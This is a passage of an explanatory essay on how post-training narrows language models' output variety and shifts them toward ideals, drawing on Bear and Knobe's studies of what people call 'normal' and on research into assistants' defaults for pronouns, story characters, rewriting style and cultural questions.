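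Surveys showed the same gap. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different Americans, and the combined answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46. Asking the model once for the distribution of public opinion reduced the difference to 0.22.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, uses this ability to describe. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five is a varied list. The researchers scored how different the answers were in meaning, with 100 as the maximum, and averaged the scores over several models:

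| | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and for jokes the probabilities added little. Human raters scored the jokes' variety at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Another model scored quality about one point lower out of 100 for poems and jokes, and three points lower for stories. Larger models gained more variety than small ones. Each request takes longer, though, because the model writes several answers.

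The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, so post-training had not erased most of it. But this is weak evidence about what caused the narrowing, since the same prompt could help whether the cause was raters' tastes or something else in training.

### Other explanations

The training objective can narrow the range of answers even if raters have no bias towards familiar text. Maximising average reward does not favour variety, because if two answers score equally, always giving the first gets the same average reward as alternating. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model only counteracts it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode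 Collapse*, argue that even the exact optimum of the penalised objective is highly concentrated under common settings. They increased variety by rescaling the rewards to spread probability over all the high-scoring answers.

In the example with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose α is zero, β is 0.1, and the third answer scores 0.3 higher than the other two. That advantage multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability from 20% to 83%. If all three scored the same, their probabilities would not change. So a model that narrows because of small differences in quality should converge on the best-scoring answer, even if the base model rarely gave it. Typicality bias should instead push the model towards the answer the base model gave most often.

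The evidence suggests that the winning answers tend to be the base model's favourites. Parikh gave several base models a shortlist of about six popular answers per category, and they ranked the 105 models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But raters may not be responsible for this, because much of the narrowing of models' answers happens before developers use any preference labels.

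Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Parikh tested versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model, saved after each stage. The share of its answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and then only to 58% after preference training. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it gave that answer 14% of the time, and preference training reduced this to 7%.

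Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of a related model, Olmo 3, that shared training methods but not training data. One version was trained on examples written by two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, then 4% more in the preference stage. Another started from that model but was trained on a wider range of examples, which reduced the loss to 38%, and the preference stage then removed a further 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and were rewarded directly, mostly for answers a program could check, kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety. Maximising reward therefore doesn't always destroy variety, at least over the amount of training these models had.

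Researchers disagree about how much preference training narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that finds that variety survives supervised fine-tuning and attributes its loss to preference training. The sampling study found that errors grew at every stage, and that they more than doubled in a Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning. So narrowing doesn't require preference labels, although they may add to it. They may also affect supervised fine-tuning indirectly, because developers often take the example answers from models that have already been through preference training.

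In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the narrowing is latent in the base model. When they asked a base version of Llama 3.1 to complete a metaphor about time, it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Supervised fine-tuning could strengthen comparisons the model already favoured but had trouble replacing them. A single training example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model learned the comparison only after five to seven copies.

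These results suggest that base models already favour certain answers when they write as assistants, and that supervised fine-tuning makes those answers dominant. Typicality bias probably narrows the range of answers further, but it doesn't look like the main cause of the narrowing in the open models that researchers have tracked through each stage of training. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on ordinary preference labels and one on labels corrected for familiarity, and compare how much variety each loses.

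### When familiarity is a good reason

Raters are sometimes right to prefer familiar text. Patients will understand "Take one tablet twice a day with food" faster than an original wording of the same instruction, and they will misread it less often. That advantage belongs in q(y), not in the bias. Zhang and colleagues matched their pairs on correctness, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so their estimate of α probably includes some reward for clarity. Matching the pairs on clarity as well would give a better estimate of the bias.

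Familiarity is a much worse guide to whether a statement is true. A false medical claim can read smoothly just because raters have seen it many times. A useful test is whether the feature that raters responded to would also benefit the person who asked. Being easy to understand usually would, but sounding familiar usually wouldn't, and it can do harm if the model then presents a common custom as the proper way to do something.

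Some loss of variety is also welcome because the lost answers are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of correct ones on tasks with checkable answers. Correct answers made up only 38% of the lost variety on a set of short programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Their post-trained models also wrote stories that beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the stories were much more alike. The judge was a language model, which may have favoured predictable stories, but a margin that large is unlikely to come from familiarity alone.

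With jokes and stories, raters can judge every pair correctly and still produce a bad result. Each rater sees the mugging joke once or twice and may reasonably find it slightly funnier than the alternative. But a user who asks for a coffee joke every morning gets the same one each time. Even unbiased raters can't detect this repetition by comparing two single jokes, but they could by comparing two sets of five.

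## Between the average and the ideal: judgments by people and models

Bear and Knobe asked one group of people how many hours of television the average person watches in a day, another group what the ideal amount would be, and a third what a normal amount would be. The answers averaged 4, 2.34 and 3.03 hours, so the estimated average was higher than the amount people considered normal. Canguilhem had argued that "normal" expresses a value, and these experiments give some idea of how much values affect what people call normal. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, with less clear results.

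### What people call normal

Television was one of 20 topics in Bear and Knobe's first study. They recruited 92 people online, and each person judged either the average, the ideal or the normal amount for every topic. The researchers had picked topics for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The last column below comes from their second study.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal | Neither large nor small |
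| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 | 3.83 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 | 5.49 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 | 23.03 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.64% | 3.50% | 15.97% | 32.46% |
| Middle school students bullied | 27.59% | 2.31% | 27.26% | 23.70% |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 | 10.00 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 | 625 |

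The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 topics (70%). If the three figures fell in random order, the normal amount would be in the middle only a third of the time. Books and taxes were two of the six exceptions, since people thought it normal to read slightly less than average and to cheat on their taxes slightly more than average.

Bear and Knobe also tested how well the average and the ideal predict the normal amount. On a logarithmic scale, the average alone explains 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, mostly because calories run into the thousands and books do not. Adding the ideal raises this to 96%, a statistically significant improvement. In a repeat with more people, three of the six exceptions were exceptions again. Bear and Knobe therefore doubt that the normal is only a weighted blend of average and ideal, and suggest that people may also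 be using the median or the mode.

That suggestion points to a weakness in the first study. The ideal lay below the average for 16 of the 20 topics, and many of these amounts, like television hours, have a mean above the typical person's amount. Someone who took "normal" to mean the typical person's amount would therefore name a figure below the mean, on the same side as the ideal, without thinking about ideals. This explanation doesn't account for exercise, where the normal amount was above the average, but the first study alone can't rule it out for most of the topics.

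In the second study, Bear and Knobe avoided the word "normal". A new group of 101 people rated amounts, such as someone watching five hours of television a day, from "very small" to "very large". The researchers used these ratings to work out which amount people would consider neither small nor large. For television it was 3.83 hours, so four hours counted as slightly large. The effect of the ideal was statistically significant but tiny, with a weight of 0.04 against 0.97 for the average. The researchers point out that they only asked about amounts within 50% of the average, which may have kept the answers close to it.

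The effect was much bigger in the third study, in which 542 people rated short descriptions of teachers, dogs, salads and other things. Some rated how average each example was, some rated how ideal it was, and others rated how good, paradigmatic or prototypical it was as an example of its category. The most average grandmother enjoys baking and loves her grandchildren but is sometimes grumpy and wants to be alone. People considered her less prototypical than a sweeter one who tells stories while she knits. Averageness alone explained 50% of the variation in how prototypical the examples seemed, and adding idealness raised this to 87%.

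### Learning what is normal for a new tool

All these results are correlations between beliefs people already had. In the fourth study, Bear and Knobe controlled both the average and the ideal by inventing a hunting tool called a stagnar. The 302 participants each saw pictures of 100 stagnars, one second per picture, with a grade from A to F for how well the stagnar worked. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones. For each participant, a computer picked the best length at random and gave lower grades to stagnars further from that length.

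Participants then moved a slider to produce either a normal stagnar or an average one. The "normal" lengths depended on both the average (a weight of 0.23) and the ideal (0.32). The "average" lengths followed the true average more closely (0.50) and moved slightly away from the ideal (−0.17). So people distinguished the average from the ideal, and their answers shifted toward the ideal only when the question was about what is normal. Because the best length was random, lopsided distributions can't explain this result. The answers were noisy, though, and the average and the ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the "normal" lengths.

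Another 389 people saw the same kind of pictures and judged whether various stagnars were large or small. Both the average (0.37) and the ideal (0.21) mattered again. Bear and Knobe disclose that they checked the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and recruited more. This practice can produce false positives, but that probably didn't happen here because the final effect was strong.

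### One concept or an ambiguous word

Bear and Knobe conclude that people have a single, "undifferentiated" notion of the normal, which mixes what is common with what is good. A sceptic could reply that "normal" has two meanings and that the researchers blended them by averaging people's answers. If 58% of the third group had taken a "normal" amount of television to mean the ideal amount and the rest the average amount, their answers would have averaged 3.03 hours even if no one had a mixed concept.

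To fit the other topics, the share of people who read "normal" as "ideal" would have to be 74% for lies but only 1% for bullying. Context could explain this wide range, since it often determines how people read an ambiguous word. The slider answers are more useful because they come from individuals. If each participant had used one of two meanings, the "normal" lengths should have clustered around the average and the ideal. Instead, 47% of them fell in between, compared with a third by chance. This is only modest evidence for a mixed concept, since careless answers could also fall in the middle.

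The stronger argument against ambiguity is that the ideal also affected judgements when the question didn't contain the word "normal". A sceptic would have to find a second meaning in "large" and "prototypical" too, which is easy for "large", since it can suggest "too large", but harder for "prototypical". A third possibility is that people store the average and the ideal separately and combine them whenever they make a judgement. Bear and Knobe admit that their results don't exclude this, but think it unlikely that people would recompute something they use so often. They add that people can learn directly that something is normal. For example, a television comedy about a gay couple can make homosexuality seem more normal to viewers without changing how common or desirable they think it is.

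The dispute affects how easily people can avoid treating what is common as proper. If "normal" has two meanings, someone who says "that's normal, so it's fine" has switched between them, and asking which one they meant will expose the mistake. If "normal" is one concept that mixes the common and the proper, there may be no switch to notice, and the speaker has to separate the two before the question makes sense. Either way, the word "normal" in a model's training corpus doesn't show which of the two the writer meant.

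### Children and generic sentences

Children readily infer what people should do from what people do, according to several studies that Bear and Knobe review. In one by Roberts, Gelman and Ho, children who learned that members of a group always eat orange berries concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat a different kind. In other experiments, children learned a simple game and then protested when somebody played it differently. The adults in those experiments had used phrases such as "This is how daxing goes", which sounds like an instruction. But in another study, children also protested after only watching an adult perform an action confidently.

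Even when experimenters made clear that certain actions weren't needed to reach the goal, children copied them and objected when other people left them out.

Bear and Knobe suggest that these children first learn that a behaviour is normal, and that their notion of the normal already includes approval. That would explain why they need no separate reason to think other behaviour is wrong. But the children may also be sensibly guessing that there is a rule, as there often is when everyone in a group does the same thing. An adult who sees that everyone in a stranger's house is barefoot will take their shoes off too. The berry study described what the group always did, which is much stronger evidence of a rule than what most members do. Telling children that 60% of the group eats orange berries would better test whether frequency alone has this effect.

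Children hear about group behaviour partly through generic sentences, and philosophers disagree about how a generic such as "Boys don't cry" comes to express a rule. Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that "boy" can refer either to young males or to those who live up to an ideal of boyhood, as in "a real boy", and that the sentence expresses a rule when it is about the second group. Haslanger instead appeals to the listener's belief that boys ought to express their nature. Bear and Knobe's account suggests a simpler explanation, that listeners learn from the sentence that crying is abnormal for boys, and being abnormal already counts against a behaviour.

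Each explanation suggests a different reply to the sentence. On Leslie's view, a listener can ask whether the speaker means all boys or only "real" ones, and on Haslanger's, a listener can deny that boys have any such nature. If the sentence relies on a notion of normal that mixes the average with the ideal, statistics on how often boys cry might weaken it somewhat, but they would not change the ideal.

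### The same questions put to GPT-4

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to GPT-4, following a 2020 study by Bear and others in which people gave the first number that came to mind for topics like those in the earlier list. For each of 36 topics, they asked GPT-4 in separate prompts for the average amount, the ideal amount and simply an amount. They predicted that the third answer, the sample, would deviate from the average towards the ideal. It did for 24 topics, or 67%. A fair coin tossed 36 times gives 24 or more heads about 3% of the time.

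The individual answers are much less convincing than the count:

| GPT-4's answers | Average | Ideal | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Calories a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 144.10 | 30.00 | 3.05 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Computer crashes a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.80 |

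A sample of 3.70 calories counts in favour of the theory because both it and the ideal of 2,000 are below the average of 2,400. But it is far below both numbers, so it makes no sense as a compromise between them. People in the 2020 study gave an average of 1,859 calories. GPT-4's samples were between 2.4 and 6 for 32 of the 36 topics, whatever the units. At temperature 0, with a longer list of 40 topics, every sample was between 2 and 4, and 30 were exactly 3.

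A habit of answering "about three" would put about as many answers on the ideal side of the average as GPT-4 did, without any pull towards ideals. GPT-4's ideal was below its average for 30 of the 36 topics, and was zero for 19 of them, including lies, parking tickets and swearing, so any small number will usually fall on the ideal side. A program that always answered 3 would land on that side for 26 of the 36 topics, two more than GPT-4.

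The two explanations make different predictions for some topics, and the habit fits the results for those topics better. Four topics had an average above 3 and an even higher ideal: exercise, sleep, carbohydrates, and fruit and vegetables. For all four, the sample was below the average, whereas the theory predicts it would be above. Over the whole list, the sample was on the ideal's side of the average for 24 topics and on the number three's side for 34.

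The habit may be another case of post-trained models failing to sample one value at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* traces this failure to the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers and links it to post-training for following instructions. GPT-4 evidently had the right figure for how many calories people eat a day, because it gave about 2,400 when asked for the average. When asked only for a number, it seems to have given a stock reply instead.

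This also weakens a second claim by Sivaprasad and colleagues. For each topic, they measured how far the sample had moved from the average towards the ideal, and found no correlation (−0.02) between GPT-4 and people. They concluded that the model's ideals don't match human ones. GPT-4's ideals were indeed stricter. For example, its ideal percentage of high school students drinking underage was zero, while people's was 13.71%. But if the samples were stuck near three, they would not match people's answers even if the ideals were identical.

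### The published version

The conference version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 500 topics and 15 models. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 topics with usable answers (68%). For the other models, the share ranged from 54% to 78%. In all five Llama models tested before and after post-training, the share was higher afterwards.

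Testing more topics doesn't answer the objection. The researchers compare their results with 50%, which is the right benchmark only if a model that ignored ideals would be equally likely to land on either side of the average. If most of the 500 ideals are below the average, as in the shorter list, a model that gives small numbers will score above 50% regardless of the number of topics. A fairer test would use equal numbers of topics with ideals above and below the average, and report the two groups separately.

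The controlled experiments are better evidence. In the main one, the researchers described an invented hobby called glubbing to GPT-4 and gave it 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each. In one version, more hours earned better grades and doctors recommended the hobby. In another, fewer hours earned better grades and doctors warned about health risks. In a third, hours near the average earned the best grades. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for a sample number to represent glubbing hours, and repeated each version 100 times.

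GPT-4 reported the average correctly in all three versions. Its samples averaged 46.7 when more was better, 36.5 when less was better and 45.0 when the middle was best. The samples also matched the scale of the list. When the average was about 545, they averaged 549 with a high ideal and 514 with a low one. A habit of answering "three" can't explain these results. Nor can a general preference for low numbers, because the samples rose when the ideal was high. Lists with no grades or with random grades produced no significant shift.

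GPT-4 may have shifted its answers partly because of how it interpreted the request. After a warning from doctors, a model could reasonably take "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours" as a request for a sensible amount. When the researchers asked for a person's hours and added that the sample should follow the distribution, the downward shift shrank from 8.5 hours to about 2. The upward shift did not shrink, so the wording can't fully explain the results.

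Samples from GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model also shifted towards the ideal, whether more or less was better. Those from Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, did not. When less was better, its samples averaged 46.9 hours, above its reported average of 45.2. The difference was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

GPT-4 also rated Bear and Knobe's descriptions of grandmothers, holidays and other things. It rated a two-month luxury tour of Europe 0 as an average holiday, 7 as an ideal one and 5.5 as a prototypical one. In 39 of the 46 cases, its ratings for being a good or prototypical example were on the ideal side of its averageness ratings. The ratings varied with the descriptions, which would not happen if GPT-4 always answered near three.

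In another test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times from lists of symptoms. For 26 of 35 lists, its estimate was shifted from its own average towards its ideal, which was usually a faster recovery. The researchers warn that a hospital using such estimates might discharge patients too early. The estimates were at least plausible, and in the few cases where the ideal was longer than the average, the estimate was longer too. But some of the shifts were slight, such as 12 weeks instead of 12.5.

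These controls show that some models' answers lean towards an ideal, especially one stated in the prompt, but they don't show that this tendency explains the count over everyday topics. The researchers' summary of the published paper, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), leaves open whether the ideals come from pretraining text or from later training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

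### Predicting what people do

The effect of post-training is easier to measure by testing base models and their post-trained versions against records of what people did. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested 120 such pairs against 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In some games, players divided a sum of money or haggled over a price. In others, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's description. The rest included the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

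For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far, and read off the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They then measured how closely these probabilities correlated with what people had chosen. The model that correlated better won the comparison. After the researchers removed pairs that gave unusable predictions, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons:

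| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The last two rows are separate tests in which nobody had a history with an opponent. In the lotteries, for example, people chose between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models did better on these tests. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. Post-trained models did better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 to 32, but base models did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4.

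The base models still won about five comparisons out of six when both models in a pair received the same plain text, so the format of the prompts doesn't explain their success. The base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the researchers explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do, which means the post-trained models weren't just choosing what they would do themselves.

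The researchers suggest that people in longer games bluff, hold grudges and punish bad offers, and that because raters seldom approve of such behaviour, post-training leads the model to assign it too low a probability. General damage from post-training would not explain the results, since the post-trained models would then have done worse on the one-shot games too. Post-training also narrows the range of a model's answers, but that alone is a poor explanation. In the one-shot games, models had to predict the share of people who made each choice, and a model that always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 should have done badly.

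But the study uses "normative" both for behaviour that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated better with the equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28), and people's choices correlated with it at 0.62. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters are unlikely to reward as good conduct. The one-shot results may instead reflect familiarity with textbook answers, as the researchers also suggest.

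Another limit is that the study uses correlations, so a model that overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points at every decision would score the same as one that got the level right. The study therefore shows that post-trained models are worse at predicting when people in longer games will cooperate or accept an offer, but not that they predict nicer behaviour overall. The participants were also playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, and all the models tested were open, and many were small. The base models' advantage grew with size within that range.

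Even with these limits, the results don't fit the idea that language models merely copy what is frequent, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting what people do. Nobody asked raters about the moves in these games, so it is an inference that the shift is towards what raters approve of. The inference is plausible, since models' answers about reporting a crime also followed what is right over what is usual. If it is correct, the kind of behaviour a model shifts towards depends on which raters the developer hired and what instructions they had.

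The reverse mistake, treating what is proper as if it were common, can therefore also occur. Someone who asks an assistant how people usually react to an insulting offer may be told that most would calmly propose a fairer split, when many would walk away. A negotiator who relied on that answer would make low offers too confidently.

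## Default behaviour when the user has not specified

Most requests to an assistant leave something unspecified. Someone who asks for a reference letter for a colleague, Sam, may not say whether Sam is a man or a woman. The assistant could write "he", because most of the Sams in such requests are men, or it could avoid pronouns and repeat the name.

### Three grounds for a default

A developer could defend a default on any of three grounds: it matches what the user most likely intended, it is the best single policy for everyone who might send the same request, or it does the least harm when it turns out to be wrong. Only the first depends on frequency alone. The second also depends on how much each group of users gains or loses, and the third depends only on how bad each mistake would be.

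Suppose Sam is a man in 90% of these requests. If the assistant always writes "he", 10% of users get a letter with the wrong pronoun. Say each mistake does 10 units of harm, because the user sends the letter without noticing. The average harm is then 1 unit per user. A letter without pronouns is a little clumsy, which does 0.5 units of harm to every user. So the neutral letter is the better policy, even though 90% of users would have preferred "he".

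In general, if a share p of users fits the common assumption, a mistake costs c and neutral wording costs everyone n, the common assumption is better only when (1 − p) × c is less than n. In Sam's case this means that a mistake has to cost less than 5 units:

| Cost of a wrong "he" | Average cost of writing "he" | Average cost of avoiding pronouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
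| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the user wants a rough draft and will rewrite it anyway, a mistake might do only 2 units of harm, and writing "he" is then the better policy. At 10 units, "he" would be better only if more than 95% of the Sams were men.

A developer who cared only about the worst outcome would choose neutral wording in the rough draft too, since it makes anyone worse off by at most 0.5 units. That developer would avoid pronouns even if only one Sam in a million were a woman, which is too cautious for a draft letter. Looking only at the worst outcome makes more sense when nobody knows how common the exceptions are, or when a mistake can't be undone.

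An assumption that fits most users can also be the worse choice when there is no neutral option. Suppose a parent asks for a biscuit recipe for a school class, and 90% of such classes have no child with a nut allergy. Leaving out the nuts loses each of those classes 1 unit of enjoyment, an average loss of 0.9 across all classes. If nuts do 1,000 units of harm to a class with an allergic child, a recipe with nuts does an average of 100 units of harm, so the assistant should leave them out even though only 10% of classes have an allergic child.

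These calculations depend on a judgement about how to compare one person's loss with another's, and counting requests can't provide the figures for that comparison. An average also doesn't show who is harmed. The wrong pronoun may harm the user very little but do a good deal of harm to Sam, who never spoke to the assistant.

If an assistant makes ten unrelated assumptions and each suits 90% of users, all ten suit only about 35% of them (0.9 to the tenth power). Defaults that are each common can therefore leave most users with at least one that is wrong for them. For the same reason, Daniels found no airman who was average on all ten measurements.

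### A love story about a nurse

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* measured a default of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The request was for a very brief, realistic love story centred on a nurse, with named characters, and it gave no hint of the nurse's gender or the partner's. The model wrote 201 stories from the request alone. It wrote another 201 for each of four fixed openings: "At the altar, the nurse and", and the same words followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple were of different sexes or the same sex. Their average verdicts were:

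| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| … "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| … "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| … "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

The figures for male and female nurses don't add up to 100%, presumably because the nurse's gender was unclear in some stories. In the stories without an opening, the nurse was almost always called Sarah.

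About one in eight American nurses is a man, so the model's default was skewed much further toward women than the profession is. Marking the nurse as female changed little, because the model already wrote the nurse as a woman without it. The opening with "their" also changed little, so a user who chose that word to leave the gender open would still have got a woman about four times in five.

Marking the nurse as male also raised the share of same-sex couples to 20%, compared with less than 1% for "her partner", although neither opening specified the partner's gender. The word "partner" can't explain the difference, since both openings contained it. The paper's explanation, which seems the most likely one, is that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. A user who changed the nurse's default gender would therefore also have changed how often the couple was same-sex, without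 asking to.

The experiment used a single prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current assistants write. They still illustrate how the three grounds apply to a default that looks harmless.

Making the nurse in a story a woman by default is fine when judged one request at a time. One story about a woman called Sarah harms nobody, and many people who ask for a story about a nurse have no particular nurse in mind, so the model often has no intention to match. Those who want a man can ask for one, and the model usually complied.

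A default applies to everyone who sends the same request. If a million people ask for a love story about a nurse and the assistant defaults to a woman, male nurses nearly disappear from the stories. An assistant that made the nurse a man in one story out of eight would please each user just as well. Varying the nurse's gender is therefore better here than always choosing a woman, and also better than hiding it, which would be awkward in a love story. Developers would probably have to aim for this variety, since post-training tends to reduce it. They would also have to choose the proportion. One in eight would match the profession, but a developer might prefer half, and employment statistics don't show which is better.

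### Revising personal stories

Van Nuenen (2026) found in *Voice Under Revision* that more recent models have strong default styles. The study used 300 true stories that people had told about their own lives, averaging 244 words and taken from oral history transcripts, written recollections and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story under three instructions, producing 2,700 revisions: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply to rewrite it.

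Van Nuenen compared three language models' rewrites of stories with the originals on 13 markers of style, such as sentence length and the density of emotional words. When the models were asked to improve the stories, each marker moved in the same direction across all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying".

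The next table gives the average size of the changes, measured roughly in standard deviations. By convention, researchers call anything above 0.8 large.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve, preserving meaning | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Rewrite | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| Improve, preserving voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

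The models changed the stories about as much when asked only to rewrite them as when asked to improve them, so the word "improve" was not responsible. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32%, but most of the markers still moved in the same direction. The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It more than halved the increase in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10 to 15%. Contractions were an exception, with almost no average loss.

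Asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice sometimes backfired. In one person's account of messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and a line about happiness that "settles over you softly". It seems to have taken "voice" to mean expressive writing in general rather than the way this person wrote.

The revisions also became more alike. Van Nuenen had a program try to match each revised story to its original among all 300, using style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's revisions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

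The original stories contain more contractions and more uses of "I" than the models' revisions, so the models can't be defaulting to polished prose because it is the usual way to tell a personal story. Yet when van Nuenen measured predictability with GPT-2, an old language model, the revisions were more predictable than the originals. The models had therefore moved the stories away from what is common in personal writing and towards text that is more predictable in general. A default that follows frequencies in too broad a body of text would produce this result, but so would raters who like polished answers or hidden instructions from the developers. The study was not designed to tell these causes apart.

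The study also had no human editors for comparison. A copy editor asked to improve the same stories would have corrected spelling and broken up run-on sentences, and might have expanded some contractions. So we don't know how much of the change is specific to language models. We also don't know how much of it readers would notice.

A polished style is probably a good default for a job application, where most people want it and a careless tone could lose them the job. In a post about a break-up, the rough wording may be part of what the writer wants to convey. An assistant can usually tell from the text which one it is editing, so it has little reason to apply the same default to both.

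### Dialect and culture

The changes were largest in the oral histories. In one interview, the chief actuary of a health insurer talked about what costs are "gonna" be next year. Gemini, asked only to rewrite the passage, replaced this with "accurately forecasting healthcare costs for the upcoming year". Contractions fell most in transcripts of speech and hardly changed in written recollections, which were already close to the style the models produce. Van Nuenen also cites work by Abdulhai and others in which models made texts more formal and impersonal even when asked to correct only the grammar.

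Van Nuenen did not test dialects separately and recommends doing so. The effect would plausibly be similar, because dialects differ from standard English in some of the features that changed most, such as informal spellings and small grammatical words. A model can easily treat "we was" as a mistake when everyone in the writer's family talks that way. A dialect speaker who asks for help with a job application probably wants standard English, but may not want it in a eulogy, where correcting a grandmother's way of speaking could be hurtful.

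A model often cannot avoid choosing between variants. For example, it may have to write either "color" or "colour", and asking the user which they prefer would waste more time than the wrong spelling. The sensible default is to follow any clue in the user's own message. This still relies on frequency, because it assumes that people who write "colour" usually want British spelling, but it is the frequency among similar messages rather than in all English text.

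Questions about customs are harder because they may not reveal where the user is. An American who asks how much to tip in a restaurant expects an answer of around 20%. The same answer could embarrass a traveller in Japan, where tipping is not customary and staff may refuse the money. The language of the question doesn't settle the matter, because someone who writes in Spanish could be in Madrid, Lima or Texas, and prompting a model in the local language doesn't necessarily overcome its cultural defaults. It also isn't always right for the answer to change with the language. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* gives the example of asking "Should I get a cat?" in English and in Spanish. If the proportions of yes and no differ, the model in effect has two defaults for one question. That might be useful for tipping, but there is no obvious reason for advice about cats to depend on the user's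 language.

When a user asks how much to tip at a restaurant without naming a country, the assistant can give the usual tip for two or three likely countries or say which country it has assumed. Either answer takes an American user a few extra seconds to read.

### How developers justify their defaults

OpenAI publishes its intended defaults in the Model Spec. Someone who asks for code, for example, may want a detailed explanation or just something that runs. A model could try to work out which from general principles every time, but OpenAI (2025) writes down defaults because it thought this impractical and likely to make the model's behaviour less predictable. In the same October 2025 version, it admitted that its defaults would not suit all users and contexts.

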